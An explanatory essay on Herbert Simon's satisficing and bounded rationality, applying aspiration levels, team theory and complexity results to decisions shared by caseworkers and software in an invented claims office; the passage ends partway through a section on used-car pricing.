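# Satisficing and bounded rationality in decisions shared by people and machines

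## What it means to settle for good enough, and to share a decision with machines

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it, without looking for the best. The term comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American scholar of economics, psychology, public administration and computing who received the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Satisficing is part of his wider idea of bounded rationality, which means sensible choice by someone with limited knowledge, time and computing power.

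Simon wrote mostly about business firms and public agencies. The same limits now apply to decisions that people make jointly with software. For example, a program scores a benefit claim, a simple rule picks out the doubtful cases, a caseworker looks at some of those, and a letter goes out. This is a shared decision because its steps are divided among several people, tools and programs. None of them has the time or the information to find the best answer for every claimant, so the people who design the process must decide what would be good enough and then check whether the process achieves it.

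### What strict optimisation asks for

Optimisation, taken literally, means choosing the option with the highest value of all those available. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) set out what the classical economic model requires of a decision-maker: knowledge of every alternative, knowledge of each one's consequences (or the ability to compute them), certainty about how one values those consequences now and later, and a single consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. The decision-maker must also be able to carry out the calculation.

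Written as a formula, the instruction looks harmless. Let A be the set of available actions and S the set of possible outcomes. V(s) is the value of outcome s, and Pₐ(s) is the probability that s follows from action a. For each action the optimiser works out

V(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) × V(s)

over all the outcomes, and picks the action with the largest sum. Every symbol carries a requirement, as Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The sum leaves no room for a consequence that nobody anticipated, and it needs a definite value for each outcome and a definite probability.

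Often the values are missing. In Milwaukee in 1934–35, Simon studied playgrounds that the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook method was to shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Simon recalled that they couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar bought on either side, and because one saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city while the other saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

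In chess the values are clear, but there is too much to compute. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position give about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Even a feasible calculation may not be worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

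Milton Friedman defended theories of maximising by arguing that they need only predict well, whether or not anybody performs the calculation. Simon answered that the usual predictions also follow from rival theories. Demand curves, for example, slope downward under many decision rules, including some foolish ones, a point Simon took from Gary Becker, who favoured the classical theory. Whoever is right about prediction, Friedman's defence is of little use to someone who has to build a decision process, because the process must run on the data and computing time available.

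### Simon's alternative

In the 1955 paper Simon replaced the finely graded V(s) with a function that takes only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Anything above that will do and anything below it won't. The dividing line is the seller's aspiration level: the lowest result on some measure that a decision-maker will accept. (A decision-maker with several goals can set one for each.)

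An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both count as satisfactory. Simon's main answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers can arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller has to decide whether the current offer is good enough. Simon added that a two-valued function can approximate a graded one when each extra dollar is worth much less above some point. This may be true for a seller who mainly needs to clear a mortgage, but the approximation is poor when every further dollar matters.

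The rest of the method is search. The decision-maker examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. If satisfactory options turn up easily, the aspiration level rises; if they prove hard to find, it falls. A more persistent searcher may hold the level steady and look further afield instead. Simon gave the method no name in 1955 and introduced the word "satisficing" in a paper the following year, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since. They reduce the basic model to three steps:

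1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If none has done so after a fixed period, change the level by a particular amount and go back to step 2.

Suppose the seller starts with a minimum of $15,000 and plans to lower it by $500 after every three refusals. Offers of $13,800, $14,200 and $14,600 arrive, and the seller refuses them all and lowers the minimum to $14,500. The seller then refuses an offer of $14,100 and accepts one of $14,700. The procedure takes five comparisons and one subtraction, and it uses no probabilities. It also risks losing an offer the seller would later accept. The $14,600 offer would have met the lower minimum, but it was gone by then, and the seller would have regretted the delay if no better offer had followed.

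People do work this way. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2016 study of the online used-car market, in which nearly all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. The intervals were shorter where more dealers competed, which suggests that dealers adapt the rule to their surroundings. According to the study, two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices simply because one has been there longer.

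Satisficing guarantees less than optimisation does. There may be no satisfactory option, or there may be several, in which case the order of search determines which one is chosen. A house seller considers offers in the order buyers make them, but in other cases somebody arranges the order and so influences the result. Satisficing does save the decision-maker a lot of effort. When Simon tried the approach on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. This was a rough trial by one player, but the gap between 100 and 10²⁴ is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

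Simon later broadened the term "satisficing" to cover a second shortcut. He argued in the lecture that a decision-maker can either look for a satisfactory answer in a fairly realistic model of the world or simplify the model until its optimum can be computed. Neither approach is better in general. For example, calculating the best output for a factory under uncertain demand is often too difficult. If the planners assume that all costs are quadratic, the best rule becomes a linear one that needs only the average forecast. That rule is optimal for the factory in the model but at best satisfactory for the real one. Similarly, software described as "optimal" is optimal only for the problem that its designers wrote down.

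### What bounded rationality is not

"Bounded rationality is not irrationality", Simon wrote in 1985, as quoted by Artinger and colleagues. People confuse the two partly because of vocabulary. Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising utility, which makes the house seller irrational by definition. Later the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued ways in which human judgement departs from the classical norms, and many readers took Simon for their forerunner. But Simon objected to applying the norm where nobody could meet its conditions. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, recalls Simon's image of a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the decision-maker's computing abilities and the other is the structure of the task. It is premature to call a rule foolish after considering only one of these, although how well simple rules perform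 is a separate question.

A subtler misreading is that bounded rationality is ordinary optimisation with the cost of thinking included. In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed the purchase of a used car this way, with the buyer searching until the cost of one more search equals the expected gain from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reading is still common in economics, where boundedly rational people count as maximisers once the analyst has included their constraints. Callebaut reports a similar "hallway syllogism", as worded by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who rejects it: bounded rationality comes down to satisficing, satisficing is just search with computing costs, and so bounded rationality is a small adjustment to the theory of optimal search.

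The syllogism has some merit, since Simon worked out an optimal version of the house sale in the appendix to the 1955 paper. In that version, the seller should accept no less on any day than the price they can expect to get by refusing and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000 or $16,000. On the last day the seller must take any offer, and the average is $14,000. The day before, the seller should therefore refuse anything under $14,000. Two days before the last, the threshold rises to $14,667, the average of $14,000, $14,000 and $16,000, because the seller can turn down a low offer the next day for the $14,000 expected on the last day.

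So an optimiser can use a threshold too, but the threshold comes from a different source. To calculate $14,667, the seller had to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's central argument was that people in general know neither these odds nor the costs of further search. Asking them to weigh the expected gain from one more offer against the cost of finding it gives them a second optimisation problem on top of the one they could not solve. Simon said in his lecture that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He conceded, however, that aspiration levels which keep adjusting might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as an optimum that allows for search costs.

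Gigerenzer, in *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality*, makes the complaint more harshly, accusing economists of having "hijacked" the term. That seems too harsh a judgment of the mathematics. When the odds are known and the calculations are manageable, a seller with a calculated threshold will do better on average than one who starts at $15,000 and works down by feel. The dispute is about how often real decisions meet those conditions.

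### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Satisficing is one way to make an unmanageable decision manageable. Another, which Simon describes in his lecture, is to divide the work among specialists and coordinate them through lines of communication and authority. People can also hand some of the work to objects. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and trained pilot, showed how this happens in an airliner preparing to land. He drew on the operations manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, and on more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer.

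An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and loses its lift if the aircraft flies too slowly. To slow down safely, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges of the wing, in several stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, and the landing itself has a target speed. Extending the surfaces much too early strains them, and extending them too late brings the aircraft close to a stall. All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, which falls as it burns fuel. An unaided crew would have to compute new speeds for every landing and remember them through the busiest minutes of the flight.

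Instead, the pilots use a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds of aircraft weight. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display on the instrument panel, finds the matching card and props it where both can see it. The card for 122,000 pounds gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. Somebody worked out the speeds for each weight long ago, so the pilot only has to find the card with the right weight to get the right speeds.

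Next, each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of the airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. From then on, instead of recalling one number, reading another and comparing them, the pilots can just see whether the needle is close to a marker. As the needle falls towards a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever. They still have to remember which marker goes with which setting. The markers also let the crew look up the speeds in a quiet phase of the flight and use them in a busy one. An interruption is much less likely to move a marker than to make a tired pilot forget a number.

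A fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug," shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who is not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. Because the marker's base is about ten knots wide, that pilot can check whether the needle points to any part of it instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The engineers did not plan this use, but chose the width to make the marker easy to find without hiding too much of the scale.

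The pilots also use speech to share and check the speeds. The pilot who is not flying reads them aloud while the bugs are being set, and the other repeats them, so each can catch the other's mistakes. During the final checklist, each pilot compares their own dial with the other's and with the card, and both confirm aloud that the settings agree. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out the height, the rate of descent and the speed relative to the target, such as "plus four" for four knots fast. The pilot flying can then keep watching the approach without having to look at the dial or calculate the difference.

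Hutchins concludes that the whole cockpit, pilots and objects together, does the remembering, and that the speed bugs do not improve the pilots' own memories. The paper is a stylised description and does not compare errors in crews with and without the bugs, so it explains how the arrangement works but not how much safety it adds. It also points to a weakness. If a pilot picks the wrong card, both dials will carry the same wrong speeds, and comparing them will not reveal the error because both settings come from the same source. The crew will find the error only if someone compares the weight on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it.

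### The claims office

A speed card is right whenever the pilot has chosen the right weight, but a program that recommends decisions on benefit claims will get some wrong even when everyone uses it correctly. Its recommendations also take longer to check, because a caseworker has to open the file, while a pilot can compare two dials at a glance. An invented claims office illustrates the trade-offs.

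| The claims office on an ordinary day | |
|---|---|
| Claims arriving | 1,000 |
| Claims the software gets right | 950 |
| Claims the software gets wrong | 50 |
| Errors among its 300 least certain cases | 40 of the 50 |
| Caseworkers | 5, with 1,800 minutes between them |
| Time for a full check of one claim | 6 minutes |
| Accuracy of a caseworker deciding independently | 92% of any group of cases |
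| The office's standard | At most 40 wrong decisions a day, every claim answered the same day, no more than five caseworkers |

The standard is an aspiration level with three parts, and a way of running the office is satisfactory only if it meets all three. Like Simon's house seller, the manager can try one arrangement after another and keep the first that passes.

Leaving everything to the software does not pass. It answers every claim on the day and needs no caseworkers, but it makes 50 wrong decisions, ten too many. Leaving everything to people is worse. Caseworkers are right 92% of the time, so they would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The office also could not get through all the claims in a day, because full checks would take 6,000 minutes, the working day of nearly seventeen caseworkers.

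The five caseworkers have 1,800 minutes and need six for each full check, so they can fully check 300 claims and must leave the other 700 to the software. If they look at all 1,000, they have 1.8 minutes for each, less than a third of the time a full check takes. The 92% accuracy applies to a caseworker who decides independently, and the manager has no grounds for expecting it from someone who has 1.8 minutes and can already see the software's answer.

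## Finding out whether a best decision can be computed

The manager of the claims office could keep trying arrangements until one meets the standard. The manager has reason to ask first whether anyone could work out the best arrangement, because settling for a good enough one loses something only if a better one could be found. Whether the best arrangement can be worked out depends on how much the manager knows and how large the problem is, and sharing a decision among several parties makes the problem much larger.

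### Five kinds of decision problem

Artinger and colleagues sort decision problems into classes, using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's scheme, the decision-maker starts with a complete list of the possible future states of the world and of the consequences each action would have in them, which makes the problem well defined.

| Class | What the decision-maker has | Example from the claims office |
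|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Complete lists, with one possible outcome for each action | Deciding how many full checks to schedule: 1,800 minutes at six minutes each allow 300 |
| Risk | Complete lists, several possible outcomes, and their probabilities | Deciding who should handle a claim picked at random: the software is wrong 5% of the time and a caseworker 8% |
| Ambiguity | Complete lists but no probabilities | Deciding whether to install a new version of the software, which will get each claim right or wrong at a rate nobody has measured |
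| Intractability | Complete lists, but too many possibilities for any person or machine to find the best in time | Writing the best joint instructions for the software and five caseworkers, covering everything each might come across |
| Uncertainty | No complete list of outcomes | Preparing for next year's claims, when a new law or a new type of fraud may bring cases nobody has imagined |

Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, but the two call for different responses. The manager can reduce ambiguity by running the new software on a few hundred old claims and counting its mistakes. If future claims resemble the old ones, the problem is then close to one of risk. The manager cannot run such a trial for a type of fraud that nobody has thought of. Savage's example of uncertainty was planning a picnic, where something unforeseeable may happen.

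Intractability depends on a problem's size, so problems of certainty, risk or ambiguity can all be intractable. Chess is intractable even though it involves no chance and both players can see the whole board. According to Artinger and colleagues, Savage placed both intractable and ill-defined problems outside the theory of expected utility. An office will usually face several classes of problem, so the manager has to classify each decision separately.

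Artinger and colleagues mainly argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimisation under risk but can do better under uncertainty. The house seller who knows the odds is deciding under risk. With three days left and the same equally likely offers of $12,000, $14,000 or $16,000, a seller who uses the calculated thresholds will get $15,111 on average. One who takes the first offer of at least $13,000, or whatever comes on the last day, will average $14,889, which is $222 less. A minimum of $15,000 would also average $15,111, but the seller would need the computation to know that.

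Under uncertainty nobody can compute a best decision to use as a benchmark, so the only way to judge a rule is to compare it with other rules on new cases. An elaborate model has many quantities to estimate, and when past data are scarce it can fit chance patterns that don't recur. A simple rule has few or none to estimate, and in some tests it has predicted better. Artinger and colleagues argue that no type of strategy is superior in general under uncertainty or intractability.

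They argue that the manager cannot turn uncertainty back into risk by calculating exactly how simple the rule should be, because that would require knowing the true process behind the data, which the manager does not know. They also reject treating every problem as uncertain just because surprises are always possible. A model that assumes known odds may be quite realistic for a lottery.

### Putting the cost of thinking into the model

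Defenders of optimisation can reply, as Stigler did with the used-car buyer, that the costs belong in the model. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that rational rules take time and effort to apply, so people have an interest in keeping those costs down. A recent version of the idea is resource-rational analysis, which, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it, includes the cost of cognitive resources in the decision-maker's utility function. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the central quantity:

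value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the deliberation

The rule is to go on thinking as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) traces this rule to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald and applies it to AI agents that must decide whether another query to a tool is worth the delay. The claims office could use it too. The software is wrong on 40 of its 300 least certain cases, or 13.3%, while a caseworker is wrong on 8%. If a wrong decision costs $100, a full check of one of these cases saves $5.33 on average. The check takes six minutes, so it is worth making only if six minutes of a caseworker's time cost less than $5.33.

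The reply has some support as an account of behaviour. Artinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people switched to simpler strategies under time pressure and generally balanced mental effort against its benefits fairly sensibly. It is less successful as a defence of exact optimisation. In a 2006 experiment by Xavier Gabaix and others, participants paid to uncover information about several options before choosing one. With three options and one attribute each, a known formula gives the best order in which to look, given the costs. With eight options and nine attributes each, the exact calculation was intractable. The participants' behaviour fitted a short-sighted rule that works in both versions. The rule compares the value of stopping now with the value of looking at one more attribute and then stopping. It weighs costs against benefits but ignores everything beyond the next step.

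A deeper objection is that working out how much to think also takes thought, which uses resources of its own. When discussing the remote digit of π, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the resources used in thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Artinger and colleagues credit the economist John Conlisk with stating the problem as an infinite regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996): if computation uses resources, then optimising the computation does too, and so on without end.

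The regress can start quickly in an office. Suppose a caseworker can judge in one minute whether a claim deserves a full check. Judging all 1,000 claims this way would take 1,000 of the 1,800 minutes and leave time for 133 full checks instead of 300. To find out whether this screening is worthwhile, the manager would have to decide how long a trial to run and then run it, which would use more of the caseworkers' time.

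Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the Nobel prize in 1994, argued that the regress is most serious for unfamiliar problems, those for which the decision-maker has no ready method. They must first find a method, and before that a good way of finding methods. Each level takes some time, so a person who insists on optimising at every level will never reach a decision. With a familiar problem, somebody has already found the method, as with the pilots' speed cards. In *What is Bounded Rationality?* (1999) Selten emphasised aspiration adaptation, a theory in which people adjust a separate target for each goal. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin discussed the regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* as part of his argument against the assumption, common even among theorists of bounded rationality, that anyone who optimises is rational.

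The regress does not make it pointless to count the cost of thinking. It means that somebody must eventually choose a method without having optimised that choice. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an AI agent that has a fixed budget of calls to a language model. A controller decides what to do next, workers do it, and both draw on the same budget:

calls left = calls left before − controller calls − worker calls

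If each cycle takes four controller calls and eight worker calls, the agent would complete five cycles in 60 calls and use a third of those calls to decide how to think. The agent can adjust its thinking within a run, but its designers chose the controller's four stages in advance.

### A team whose members see different things

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop team theory, which extends the problem from one decision-maker to several who share a goal but have different information. Each member follows a rule for acting on what they see, and the task is to find the set of rules that gives the best expected result for the team. Because no member has a private interest, any difficulty comes from dividing information and action among them.

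A team can get stuck on a decision that is not its best. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, distinguish rules that are best for the team overall from rules that are "person-by-person" optimal, where no member can improve the result by changing their own rule alone. Suppose two caseworkers handle linked claims from one household. They save ten minutes if both file by address, four if both file by surname, and nothing if they file differently. If both file by surname, their rules are person-by-person optimal, because either of them would make things worse by switching alone, but they save six minutes less than they could. A central planner could tell both to file by address. But even when a planner has calculated the value of each joint action, members who act separately cannot tell from those values which one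 to choose if two are equally good, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

Another difficulty is that one member's action can change what another member sees. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem of this kind, which became known as Witsenhausen's counterexample. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, state it for two members, here called the mover and the guesser:

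1. Chance produces a number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
2. The mover sees the number exactly and may shift it, at a cost of k² times the square of the shift.
3. The guesser sees the shifted number blurred by random noise with standard deviation 1, and guesses what it is. The cost is the square of the error.

The team wants the lowest expected total cost. A linear rule multiplies what a member sees by a fixed number. In similar problems, linear rules are best if each member also knows what earlier members knew when they influenced what that member sees. Here the guesser lacks the mover's information, and linear rules can do badly. In the classic case, σ is 5 and k is 0.2, and the best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.96. If the mover instead shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the average cost of the shifts is about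 0.40. The guesser can nearly always tell 5 from −5 despite the noise, so the guess adds almost nothing to the cost. The total is less than half that of the best linear pair because the mover's action also gives the guesser information.

Lu and Li proved that linear rules are best for every positive k when σ is at most 0.5. For larger σ, they are best exactly when k is at or above a threshold, which is about 1.98 for σ = 5. Below the threshold, the mover's best rule is not a "tame" function. Tame functions are a broad family that includes everything built from polynomials and excludes functions that oscillate forever. After 58 years there is still no simple formula for the best rule in the classic case, and Lu and Li's theorem rules out a large class of candidates. Simple rules may still perform well. Lu and Li cite earlier work by Pulkit Grover, Se Yong Park and Anant Sahai, who found strategies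 that perform within a constant factor of the optimum for all values of k and σ.

A claims office faces the same difficulty whenever a caseworker learns about a claim mainly from the software's output. The designers have to choose an output that both handles the claim well and informs the caseworker well, and the best output for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

### Counting the joint plans

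Suppose two members each receive one of 10 signals and choose among 3 actions. A plan for one member lists an action for every signal, so each member has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans. Together they have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint plans.

A large number of plans does not by itself make the best one hard to find. A person working alone also has 59,049 plans but can find the best one with 30 evaluations, by comparing the three actions for each signal separately. This works because the best response to one signal does not depend on the response to another. Two members cannot divide their problem this way. Ann's best action when she sees signal 4 depends on what Ben will do, and Ben, who does not know what Ann has seen, has to choose an action that suits her whole plan. A computer can still avoid checking all 3.5 billion joint plans by going through Ann's 59,049 plans and finding Ben's best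 reply to each with 30 evaluations. This takes about 1.8 million evaluations, which is easy for a computer, but the number triples with every signal added to Ann's list.

It grows much faster when the members act more than once. If each receives a second signal and acts again, a plan needs an action for each of the 10 first signals and for each of the 100 possible pairs of signals. That makes 110 entries, so each member alone has 3¹¹⁰ plans, or about 3 × 10⁵². A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need around 10³⁶ years. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the general formula. With N members, a actions, o signals and T steps, the number of joint plans is a raised to the power

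N × (oᵀ − 1) / (o − 1)

Their members also act once before any signal arrives, which adds one entry to each plan and makes 111 in the example.

### What the complexity result rules out

No fast method can solve every team's problem the way the shortcut solves Ann and Ben's. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for planning over a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon), where each member sees only part of the situation and everyone's actions together determine what happens next.

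Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that have such a method. Planning for one decision-maker who sees everything is in P. With K states, K actions and K steps, it takes on the order of K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). Planning for one decision-maker with a partial view is PSPACE-complete, which means that it belongs to the class PSPACE and is at least as hard as anything else in it. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. Bernstein and colleagues showed that planning for two or more decision-makers with different views is NEXP-complete when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a machine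 that guessed correctly could confirm a "yes" answer in exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square floor with tiles, where rules specify which types of tile may lie next to each other. The puzzle's description can be very short even when the floor is enormous, since 21 binary digits can specify a floor about a million tiles wide, with a trillion positions. In a shorter version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman turn the puzzle into a task for two team members. Two positions on the floor are picked at random, and each member is told only one of them. Each member then names a type of tile, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid floor. A single person who knew both positions could make up two compatible answers on the spot, but the separated members need to agree in advance on a tile type for every position. They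 can be sure of never losing a point only if a valid covering of the whole floor exists, so anyone who can find the team's best plan can also solve the puzzle.

Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on the open question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Theorists have proved that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. NEXP contains all the problems solvable in exponential time, so it differs from P, and a NEXP-complete problem cannot have a polynomial method. If P equals NP, planning for a team could be done in ordinary exponential time, but still not in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues also found that the problem remains just as hard when the members' combined observations would reveal the whole situation. They add that no algorithm can settle every case when the number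 of steps in the plan is unlimited.

Setting an aspiration level does not remove the difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether any joint plan achieves an expected reward of at least K. A satisficer faces the same question, and in the worst case the answer is infeasible to compute. But a satisficer can stop at the first plan that meets the threshold and, if none turns up, can lower the threshold or change the process without proving that no satisfactory plan exists.

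The theorem applies to methods that must work for every problem of the type, however large, so it does not show that any particular problem is hard. A computer can solve Ann and Ben's one-round problem in a few seconds, even by brute force. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through many thousands of cities. Artinger and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that nobody can find the shortest route through 50 cities, for which there are more than 10⁶² possibilities.

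Special structure can also make a large problem manageable. Karabulut and Braun study teams with interchangeable members, where only the number of members following each plan matters. In their example, 12 members each have 8 possible plans, which gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint plans. Counting only how many members follow each plan reduces this to 50,388 combinations. Computation then grows only polynomially with the number of members, although it still grows steeply with the number of steps. Five caseworkers with the same training and duties might be nearly interchangeable, but a caseworker and a program would not.

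The designers of a process can also make the problem easier by letting the members share what they know. Bernstein and colleagues mention a tractable method from 1982 for teams that exchange all their information at every step, even if it arrives one step late. When a team shares information only every so many steps, the number of states a later method must consider grows doubly exponentially with the length of the gap. An office could approximate constant sharing with a common case file that every caseworker and program updates, but reading it would take time. If caseworkers spent two minutes on the file before each six-minute check, they would complete 225 checks a day instead of 300.

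## Setting the standard for good enough

A manager who cannot compute the best arrangement still has to define a good enough one in terms that somebody else could check. "Few mistakes at a reasonable cost" is too vague, because two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the office had succeeded. The claims office's standard leaves less room for disagreement because it sets separate numerical limits on mistakes, delay and staff, each with its own measure. Because the limits are separate, the manager doesn't have to decide how many mistakes a day's delay is worth.

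### A separate level for each goal

Simon first defined the aspiration level in terms of an option's overall value. Artinger and colleagues point out that later in the 1955 paper he thought it more realistic to set a level for each attribute. A family looking for a house might want to pay at most $300,000, have at least three bedrooms and travel no more than 40 minutes to work. A four-bedroom house at $280,000 fails if the journey takes 50 minutes, whatever its other merits. If the family decides to accept a 50-minute journey, the house becomes satisfactory without their having to say how many minutes a bedroom is worth.

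In 1956 Simon applied the idea to an imaginary organism with several needs, such as food and water. These are scattered around it, and it can see only a short distance and store a limited amount of each. To survive, it has to find each one before its store runs out. It can wander until it sees something it is short of and then go to it. An exchange rate between food and water would not help, since plenty of one does not make up for having none of the other. The strategy works only in suitable surroundings, and the organism would starve if food were much scarcer.

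People choosing ordinary goods also seem to use a separate level for each attribute. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, who tracked people's eye movements as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with separate levels predicted their behaviour much better than an expected utility model did. When people found a packet that met every level, they gathered a little more information to confirm the choice, then stopped.

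### Raising and lowering the levels

A decision-maker with several levels needs to know which one to relax when no option meets them all, and which to tighten when an option meets them easily. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed an answer in 1962, which they called aspiration adaptation theory. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explained it with the example of a firm that cares about profit and market share. The procedure runs as follows:

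1. Choose the goals and divide each into steps, such as profit in millions of dollars and market share in units of five percentage points.
2. Rank the goals by urgency, and choose one as the retreat variable, the goal on which to give way.
3. Start from some combination of levels, perhaps last year's, and find out whether any plan achieves it.
4. If no plan does, lower the retreat variable one step at a time until one does.
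5. Then try to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is impossible, try the next most urgent.
6. When no goal can go up any further, carry out the plan.

Suppose the firm starts with targets of $2 million in profit and a 10% market share, both of which it can achieve. It ranks profit first and finds that $3 million is possible but $4 million is not. It then raises its market share target to 15%, finds that it can improve neither goal further, and stops. If it had ranked market share first, it might have reached 25% and stopped with a profit of $2 million. The theory has no common scale for judging which result is better, so whoever ranks the goals has a large influence on the outcome.

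Selten does without a common scale partly because checking whether a large body of preference judgements is consistent is NP-complete. No known method does this quickly in every case. His earlier paper, *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996), also treats the resources used in deciding as a goal, so an office could set a level for its caseworkers' time as well as for mistakes.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory in an experiment where participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. The participants knew which factors influenced which others but not by how much. They chose their own goals and the level to aim for on each, and a program showed whether a combination of levels was feasible. In 92% of periods they finished with more than one goal. As the theory predicts, they usually raised exactly one level when they could improve on a combination, lowered exactly one when it was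 infeasible, and otherwise carried out the plan. The most successful participant, who set goals for profit, quality and brand awareness in every period, earned over 94% of the profit that an exact calculation would have produced.

The software gave participants goals and levels to adjust, which made it easy for them to behave as predicted. Participants who understood the market may also have chosen better goals and earned more, so the link between goals and profits does not show that good goals caused the profits. In a second experiment, which had a control group, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Some set goals, including how many defaults the institution should be able to survive, while others only chose investments. Selten reported that the participants who only chose investments took more and more risk while nothing went wrong, although they had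 learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods. The group with explicit goals took a steadier level of risk.

The theory also describes some of the software that people write. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011) asked nearly 70 people how they would solve two fairly simple optimisation problems, and had nearly 100 others write programs to solve them. They also studied people negotiating with each other and with two programs built by experts. The large majority of people and programs used key elements of the theory, even when the people could have found an optimum. A program can therefore satisfice because its author did.

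### How the office arrived at 40

Before the claims office had software, seventeen caseworkers decided every claim in full and got 80 of the 1,000 daily claims wrong. The office now has five caseworkers and wants to keep answering every claim the same day. The manager sets the limit on mistakes in steps of ten, starting at 30. The best design leaves 34 mistakes, so the manager has to relax one of the target levels.

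Allowing an extra day for each claim would not help, because another 1,000 claims arrive the next morning and the caseworkers still have only 1,800 minutes a day. Hiring a sixth caseworker is no more promising. The existing five already have time to check the 300 least certain cases, and the software gets only 10 of the other 700 wrong, or 1.4%. A caseworker who decided a random selection of those 700 would get 8% wrong and so would add mistakes on average. The manager therefore holds staff and speed fixed and relaxes the limit on mistakes by one step, to 40, which the 34-mistake design meets. The manager stops searching there, already knowing that a limit of 30 cannot be met and having decided to keep all five caseworkers.

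Smaller steps would have produced a stricter standard. In steps of five, the manager would have stopped at 35, although that leaves almost no allowance for a bad day. The starting point and the ranking matter too. If the manager had started from the old office's 80 mistakes and used Simon's basic rule of taking the first satisfactory option, the software working alone would have passed with 50 mistakes. Under Selten's procedure, the manager would keep tightening the levels in order of urgency. Ranking accuracy first takes the manager from 80 mistakes a day down to 40, while ranking savings on staff first leads to an office with no caseworkers and 50 mistakes a day.

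A decision-maker can also set a minimum for each goal, so that repeated small concessions do not add up to an unacceptable result. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues built such minimums into a small AI model in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026). The model compromises on one goal at a time and rejects every option if each would push a goal below its minimum.

### Evidence from used-car dealers

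The used-car study mentioned earlier, which first circulated in 2016, tests in detail whether firms adjust aspiration levels outside the laboratory. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed two BMW models for 15 months on Autoscout, a website that listed most of the used cars sold in Germany. They tracked the prices of 16,356 cars at 628 dealers, matching cars with the same advertised features and similar mileage, and interviewed 55 dealers.

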